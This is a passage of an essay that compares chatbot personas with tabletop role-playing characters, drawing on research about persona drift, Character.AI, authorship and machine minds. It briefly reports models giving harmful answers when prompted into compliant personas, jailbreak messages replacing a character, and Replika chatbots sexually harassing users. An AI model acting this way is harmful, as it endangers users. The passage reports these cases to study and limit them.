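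Pushing a model's internal activity along this axis changed the character. When the researchers told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, it said Alibaba had developed it. After a push away from the Assistant, it said it came from São Paulo. In models without post-training, a push toward the Assistant end produced more speakers with supportive jobs, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer with a religious purpose. This fits the persona selection model's claim that developers refine a character the language model could already portray.

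To see how conversations move the persona, Lu and colleagues had other language models act as users. They ran 100 conversations of up to fifteen turns on each of four subjects. The Assistant stayed close to its default in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away when the simulated user talked through emotional problems or questioned it about AI and self-awareness. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. The persona therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on where it was before, although that message also depends on the earlier conversation.

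Distance from the Assistant doesn't determine which character the model plays instead. An angel and a demon are about equally far away, but a model playing the demon gives harmful answers more often. Still, replies near the Assistant very rarely led to harmful answers, so a developer can limit what users do to the persona by keeping the model close to the Assistant. Lu and colleagues prevented the internal activity of Qwen and Llama from moving too far from the Assistant, then gave the models prompts that assigned a character likely to comply with harmful requests. The rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, and the models did no worse on tests of ability.

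Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) report in *Many Are My Names* that a model keeps much of the Assistant even when it plays another role. They studied 42,500 short samples of text from Gemma 3 4B, a small model. In some samples the model answered as the Assistant, in others it answered as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog named Poppy, and in the rest it wrote stories. The researchers separated the model's internal activity into features, then strengthened and weakened each one to see what it did. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for all four roles. A feature connected with being an artificial system was active in 47% to 99% of samples, depending on the role. Characters in the stories had almost none of the Assistant's traits. The researchers leave open whether a role such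 as Poppy is an altered Assistant or a different character built from shared parts.

They also found features that switch the model from detached writing to an immersed style, in which it writes from inside the character. One of these was active in only 4.3% of the Assistant's samples, but the figure reached 23% for some messages in which the user expressed stress. In these cases the Assistant could become theatrical and add stage directions. A small follow-up compared twelve emotional conversations with twelve neutral ones, each ten turns long. Gemma entered the immersed state immediately in the emotional conversations, and Llama 3.1 8B entered it by about the fourth turn, but neither did in the neutral ones. A user who only wants comfort may therefore bring out a different persona without asking for it.

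Both studies used artificial messages and models much smaller than the leading ones, so the effects may be weaker or stronger in current commercial chatbots.

### When users write the character

Users can also create a persona for other people. Character.AI, a site with over 20 million monthly users in October 2024, requires creators to supply only a name and a greeting, the character's first message. In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, Lee and Joseph (2026) studied 2.1 million English greetings and found that only 33% of characters had the optional long description (up to 500 characters of text) and only 4% had a definition (up to 32,000). For most characters, the company's model had to supply nearly everything beyond the opening scene.

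Creators often borrow their material too. About a quarter of the characters belonged to an existing fictional or real-world fandom, and the model had presumably learned something about many of them from its training text.

A greeting can settle facts about the user as well as the character. Lee and Joseph found that greetings often made the user less powerful and more feminine than the others in the scene. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, collected the text that creators had written for 5.76 million characters and examined a sample closely. Many of the romantic characters came with a user role that involved dependence or unequal power, such as the character's assistant. The most popular characters in the sample had a median of nearly 29 million messages. Every conversation with a given character began from the same creator's text, but how it continued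 depended on the user's replies and a new series of random draws.

Kieserman and colleagues found no consensus among users on whether the platform, the creator or the person chatting was responsible when a character did something unwelcome. Some Reddit users complained that characters made a scene too sexual or violent, while others complained of the opposite. The researchers' collection includes what creators wrote but not what the characters then said, so it can't show how often the creator's text was at fault.

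The question can be grave. Lee and Joseph mention a lawsuit alleging that Character.AI was at fault in the suicide of a fourteen-year-old boy, who had spent much of his last weeks talking to a chatbot version of Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. The company barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025.

### Separating model, prompt and chance

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, estimated how much the model, the prompt and random sampling each affect the answers, although they asked the models to think of uses for a plastic bottle rather than play a character. They gave twelve models ten versions of the request, one of which assigned a highly creative identity, and ran every combination 100 times. An automated system scored the originality of the ideas, and the researchers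 counted the ideas in each answer.

| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 41% | 51% |
| Which prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeating the same request to the same model | 11% | 34% |

The prompt strongly affected how original the ideas were but had very little effect on how many there were, as expected, since the prompts didn't focus on quantity. Chance had a much larger effect on the number of ideas. Someone who tried each prompt only once could easily mistake a lucky result for a better prompt.

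These percentages depend on what the researchers compared. Ten prompts ranging from a judge to a talking dog would probably have given the prompt a larger share. The model's share reflects more than training, because it also includes each company's default settings, such as temperature. All twelve models learned from human writing, but the table doesn't show the influence of the people who wrote it, because a source common to all the answers doesn't appear as variation.

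## The table and the chatbot compared

People who chat with characters on Character.AI may already be playing a role-playing game. Ask and Sihvonen (2025), in *Roleplay with chatbots on character.ai*, argue this from an ethnography of the site between 2022 and 2024. They followed fans of Simon "Ghost" Riley, a soldier in the video game Call of Duty: Modern Warfare II. The game had unexpectedly attracted many women and queer fans, who gathered on TikTok and then began making chatbots of Ghost. Ask and Sihvonen describe the site as an open-world text role-playing game in which users create the storylines, with no explicit rules and no way to win. The chatbot's limited memory shapes play, as do the conventions of fan fiction and romance, such as two travellers reaching an inn with only one free bed. Many of the players don't think of themselves as gamers.

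A study of one character with devoted fans provides little evidence about people who ask a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet. It also doesn't show who or what shapes a chatbot's character the way Nadia, Tom and the dice shape Wren.

| At the table | With a chatbot | What matches | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game designer | Developer | Sets limits for characters that other people create | The developer also supplies a finished character and can change it after release |
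| Character sheet | System prompt or creator's form | A short record that leaves most of the character open | The prompt doesn't fix the odds of any action, and the user may never see it |
| Game master | User | Sets scenes, plays other people, corrects mistakes | The user can't change the model's training or lift the company's limits |
| Fellow player | User | Talks to the character and reacts to it | The user can delete or rewrite the character's lines |
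| Player | The language model, if anyone | Produces the character's words and choices | No person makes the choices |
| Dice | Sampling | Settles things that nobody chose | Acts on every token, unseen, with no question to answer |

### Developers and designers

Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, compare AI companies with novelists and video game developers. A novelist controls every word until publication and almost nothing afterwards. Game developers leave some choices to players but can alter a game after release. AI companies have less control than game developers over what happens in the fiction, but they can adjust a chatbot's personality, put subjects off limits and monitor how people use it.

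The designer of a tabletop game is closer to the novelist. Marc Miller could soften Traveller's survival roll in 1981, but a group that preferred the 1977 booklets could keep using them. When the company behind the companion chatbot Replika found that its chatbots were sexually harassing users, it updated them to reduce erotic role-play. Users could return to an older version only if the company let them.

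Developers also supply a finished character, the Assistant, which most game designers don't. Gygax's rules, for example, explain how to make a fighter. In this respect the Assistant resembles the Robilar that convention organisers handed to strangers, except that the organisers couldn't listen in on every table.

Voinea and colleagues argue that a company is more responsible for its chatbot's conversations because it can monitor them. They hold people responsible for harm that a reasonably prudent person would have foreseen and could have taken steps to prevent. A company can't predict what its chatbot will say to a particular user, but it can foresee that some users will become attached to a persona, and it can look for replies that encourage self-harm. Gygax could do nothing similar for the players at Tom's table. The argument is persuasive, although they concede that monitoring software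 misreads sarcasm and context. Better monitoring would presumably intrude more on private conversations.

### The character sheet and the prompt

Ask and Sihvonen use the term "character sheet" for the form that people fill in to create a character on Character.AI. In *Social Chatbots and Character*, Bell (2026) lists the form's parts, including a name, a picture, a tagline, a greeting and a longer description. Users can describe themselves in a separate "User Persona" field, so they may have a sheet too.

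Bell tried a character called Wise Old Man, who greeted her with "Hey there, kiddo" and then praised sunshine and exercise. The creator had written a name and greeting that suggested the character's age and manner, and the model filled in the rest with a stereotype of a slightly patronising old man. The players Fine observed did something similar when they reduced hobbits to furry feet and theft.

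Wren's sheet is more exact than a prompt, because anyone who knows Tom's target can calculate her chance of getting over the wall. If a prompt describes a thief as an excellent climber, the model will probably write that she climbs well, but nobody can calculate her chance from the prompt. That chance may also change with the wording of the user's message.

Nadia also knows what is on her sheet and can argue about it. But a user who can't see the system prompt may mistake a business's instruction for a trait of the character. If the sailor keeps recommending a brand of rum, the user can't tell whether the character likes it or someone is paying for the advertisement.

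### The empty seat

A chatbot user often does what Tom does. She sets the scene on a ship in a storm, speaks for the captain and tells the sailor that the mast has broken. At other times she acts more like Ines, talking to the sailor as another character and waiting to hear what he will do.

One user can take all these parts with the same persona. Voinea and colleagues describe a woman called Ayrin who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend named Leo. She chose his temperament, as a player does when creating a character, and told him about one of her fantasies. The model built on the fantasy by giving Leo two other lovers. Ayrin hadn't chosen this and had to respond to it as a fellow player would.

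But she didn't speak for Leo, so someone or something else was in the player's position. In the Reddit posts that Bell studied in the summer of 2024, users often put "the bot" there, complaining that it forgot which character it was role-playing, as they might about an inattentive friend. Others blamed the character's creator or the site's developers. Bell concentrated on popular posts and usually couldn't see the conversations behind them, so these complaints may not be typical.

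Some users suspected that a human was playing the character. One became convinced when a character broke off to say "wait what". Another sent the same message to the same character from several phones and decided from the replies that no real people were involved. At a table, a player who says "wait, what?" has usually stepped out of the fiction, but a chatbot can produce the same words when no one has stepped out.

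The philosophers Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street consider whether the language model is the player in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. They imagine two players, Roberta and Callum. If Roberta makes her ruthless queen do something absurd, Callum can stop and discuss it with Roberta. Keeling and Street doubt that a chatbot's persona has a player's mind behind it, because several copies or versions of a model may contribute to one conversation. They also cite evidence from Marks and colleagues that post-trained models write much like models without post-training when they aren't producing dialogue. The evidence is mixed, though, because Marks and colleagues also found that a model favoured the Assistant's preferences when it was writing the outcome of a user's coin toss.

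The most serious objection to comparing the chatbot's persona with Wren is that no human performs the persona. Nadia can want things for Wren, agree to abide by a bad roll, and answer to the others at the table for what Wren does, but no person does these things for the persona.

### Rolling and sampling

Tom chose when Nadia would roll for the garden wall, and she rolled in front of everyone. They all knew the roll would decide whether Wren got over, and they had agreed to accept the result. Tom then described the 8 as torn ivy.

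Sampling happens at every token, out of the user's sight, and without anyone posing a question for it to settle. When the draw produced "wedding" in the retired sailor's sentence, the user hadn't asked whether he was married. Like Tom with the ivy, the model continued from what it had been given, and it supplied a wife.

A 300-word reply takes roughly 400 draws. If the most likely token had a 99% chance each time, the software would pick it in every draw only about 2% of the time (0.99⁴⁰⁰), so nearly every reply would depart somewhere from the most predictable one. Most of these departures change a word without changing the character, but a few, like the wedding, change his life, and the user can't tell beforehand which draw will matter.

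Neither a tabletop character nor a chatbot's character depends on chance. Some groups play without dice, and a model can still play a sailor at a temperature of zero, where its words are not sampled at random.

Many chatbots have a "regenerate" button, which discards the last reply and produces a new one from the same conversation. A user can press the button repeatedly, like rerolling dice, until she gets the character she wants, much as some Traveller players discarded unwanted characters. If one reply in five makes the sailor a widower, a user who generates ten replies has an 89% chance of getting at least one widower. Regenerating can change everything in the reply, including what the sailor says and how he feels, whereas one of Fine's referees replaced only the monster when he rerolled an encounter. The model normally continues from text that no longer includes the discarded reply, but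 everyone at Tom's table would remember the first roll.

Users can sometimes rewrite a chatbot's reply, much as a player might report a roll of 8 as a 12, except that nobody is deceived. Lamerichs (2023), in *Character.ai and Chatbots as the Next Step in Fandom*, describes doing this with a chatbot of Saru, a character from *Star Trek: Discovery*. She could spend hours correcting its replies, and it would still make similar mistakes about Saru's past, relationships and interests. In Pendragon, a knight's deeds can raise the scores that govern his later conduct, but Lamerichs's corrections fixed individual lines and did little to prevent later mistakes. This was one user's experience in 2023, and newer models may know Saru's history better.

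### Judging conduct and training it

Under the old Dungeons & Dragons rules, Tom judged Garrick only after Garrick had robbed his hosts. The penalty worked through Ines, because seeing her fighter lose a level gave her a reason to play him differently. A developer, by contrast, tries to change what a persona is likely to do before users meet it. Developers also judge conduct, often by scoring sample replies during training, but this has already changed the model by the time a user arrives.

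Like a character's alignment, a written specification such as Claude's constitution can be read as an instruction or as a description. The developer writes it to guide conduct that hasn't happened yet, and if the training works, it also describes the Assistant accurately. If the training fails, the Assistant's conduct won't match it. Tom changed Garrick's alignment to fit what Garrick had done, but a developer whose Assistant began lying to users would probably keep the specification and retrain the model.

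The helm of opposite alignment resembles training more than the ordinary penalty does, because it changed what a knight valued. It still relied on the player to act out the new values. Pendragon's trait scores also resemble training, because they make conduct more or less likely without guaranteeing it.

A developer's training can also interfere with a character that a user has written. In one post in Bell's study, a user complains about a supposedly "pure evil character suddenly growing a conscience" when the user mentions being sad. The Assistant's habits may be carrying over into the role, as Danilov and colleagues' results for a small model suggest. But the same user also complains that calm characters turn violent over a harmless joke, so training in kindness can't explain every lapse.

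### Agreement and a change of model

A user's assent works much like a group's under Baker's principle. If the sailor mentions a wife and the user asks her name, the conversation continues as though he is married. In terms of Lehman's questions, consent stands until the user withdraws it by objecting, or by editing or regenerating the reply.

It is harder to say whether anyone else has to agree. The model usually continues from whatever the user declares. When it refuses, it is often because the developer set a limit through training or filters. This gives the developer something like a standing veto over certain kinds of events, without knowing anything about this sailor.

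A user talking to a character from an existing story may also appeal to the published version. Bell talked to a chatbot of Pip Pirrup, the *South Park* character based on the hero of Dickens's *Great Expectations*. The chatbot called Estella "a sweet girl", which contradicts both works. Bell calls responses that judge a character against versions from elsewhere "transmimetic". One Reddit user summed up such a response as "erm…okay no". But a user who liked the idea could have played on, and Estella would then have been kind in that conversation. Kuntz took a similar view when he accepted that Tenser was alive in another Dungeon Master's campaign.

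After a change of model, the character may no longer fit facts that the user has already accepted. If the company runs the next reply on an identical copy, the character shouldn't change, because the copy computes the same probabilities from the same text. No substitute player matches the original player that closely. A new version of the model is more like Ines when she filled in for Nadia. It may receive the entire conversation, which is more than Ines knew about Wren, but it can have different tendencies.

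Keeling and Street think the character continues as long as the new model can portray it faithfully. They compare this with the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men hold in turn. They think it matters that earlier events keep affecting later behaviour. For example, if a user scolds the Assistant for being condescending, it may apologise at length the next time it is condescending. They also allow for gradual change, like that of a person growing up, but think that a message designed to break a model's restrictions may abruptly replace one character with another.

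Recognition is less settled for a chatbot than at a table. Nadia's group could choose whether to let Ines play Wren and whether to accept what she did. Users can say that a new model has ruined a persona, but the company usually decides when to replace the old model.

### Developer and user as authors

On Livingston's theory, the developer and the user do not jointly author the sailor, because they share no plan for him. The developer planned a chatbot that could play many roles and never heard of the sailor the user planned. A Character.AI creator who writes an opening scene for other people to continue comes closer to joint authorship, but the creator and the user still don't know each other's plans for what follows.

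Under this theory, the user may be the sailor's sole author even though she never intended the wedding. But if she only typed "tell me a story" and accepted whatever appeared, her intention probably covers too little of the sailor to make her his author.

Hick's test for authorship is the power to select and arrange. A developer who has never heard of the sailor could still meet it, but the developer has only general power, such as making cruel sailors rare. The user can keep this sailor's wife, rewrite her or regenerate the reply that introduced her, so Hick's theory favours the user as the sailor's author. The default Assistant is different because the developer selected its traits before any user arrived, so there the theory favours the developer.

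However, the power to change a story isn't enough to make someone its author. Someone who types "go on" to a chatbot ten times could have changed the story at every step but never did. Similarly, Tom could have struck out Wren's barefoot childhood, but he didn't become its author by letting it stand.

The University of Exeter's *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence*, which describes a study by the philosopher Tom Roberts, reports that AI characters have no author in the traditional sense. If a traditional author is one person who settles everything about a character, Wren doesn't have one either. By the standard Voinea and colleagues use, a company could still be to blame for a persona's encouragement of self-harm even if the company didn't author the words.

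### Fiction, illusion or mind

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats personas as characters in games of make-believe. One of his examples is ELIZA, an early program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote to parody a psychotherapist. In this role, called DOCTOR, it mostly repeated people's statements and asked simple questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took such reactions as evidence of delusion. Mallory thinks she was pretending, much as a theatregoer can cry over a character's death without believing that anyone has died. If the secretary had thought DOCTOR was a person, she might have worried about switching the computer off at night.

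Mallory borrows his account of make-believe from the philosopher Kendall Walton, in which a prop can make something true in a game whatever its maker intended. A banana can serve as Brutus's dagger, although the farmer who grew it never intended it to. In the same way, a chatbot's text can make it true in the user's game that a sailor has a wife, even if the software meant nothing by it. The sailor is a character in that game and is distinct from the software, as DOCTOR was from ELIZA.

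Tabletop play supports this part of fictionalism well. Nadia's 8 helped make it true in the game that Wren fell, and nobody thinks the die was trying to tell them that. Tabletop play gives less support to the claim that chatbot users know they are pretending. Nadia can see Tom across the table, and she puts the sheet away when the session ends. Voinea and colleagues argue that companies design chatbots in ways that blur this boundary between pretence and ordinary life. The persona may remember earlier conversations, it agrees too readily, and it is available at any hour in an app that looks like the one people use to message friends.

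The users who feared that a human was typing were unsure what they were taking part in. Their confusion is consistent with Mallory's view, because he denies only that delusion is necessary or normal. According to the University of Exeter release, people have few qualms about wiping a chatbot's memory or switching it off, which suggests that most don't treat it as a person.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch holds that the user's companion is an illusion. As Keeling and Street report his argument, ten replies in one conversation may come from ten copies of a model in ten data centres, connected only by the written record. He concludes that no single companion with a continuing mind is present throughout. An Ars Magica guard can remain the same character when different people play him, but this doesn't answer Birch, because the guard only persists as a character in a story and Birch's claim is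 about a mind.

Keeling and Street defend the opposite view, that a persona can have a mind, using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern. On this theory, something has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour better, for the effort involved, than describing its physical parts or its design. They contrast a persona with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If the castaway's brother joined him on the island and both separately predicted what Wilson would do, they would have no reason to agree, because Wilson does nothing they could check their predictions against. Two chatbot users, by contrast, can predict whether a persona will refuse a request, then make the request and find out.

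The comparison with tabletop games helps this argument more than it helps the other two. Callum can predict much of what happens in his game by thinking about what the queen wants. He can predict it equally well by thinking about Roberta, who is trying to play the queen convincingly, and this also covers the moments when Roberta stops playing. So he can explain what happens without supposing that the queen has a mind of her own. If nothing plays a persona the way Roberta plays the queen, this reason for denying the persona a mind doesn't apply.

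Tabletop play can't show that a chatbot's character has no player behind it, or that being predictable by attributing beliefs and desires is enough for having a mind. Keeling and Street don't try to prove Dennett's theory, and they leave open whether a persona could be conscious. They also accept that telling a model "You are a pirate" may produce only the usual pirate talk, which anyone could predict without attributing beliefs or desires to it. The "kiddo" and the advice about sunshine from Bell's Wise Old Man may also be only stock talk.
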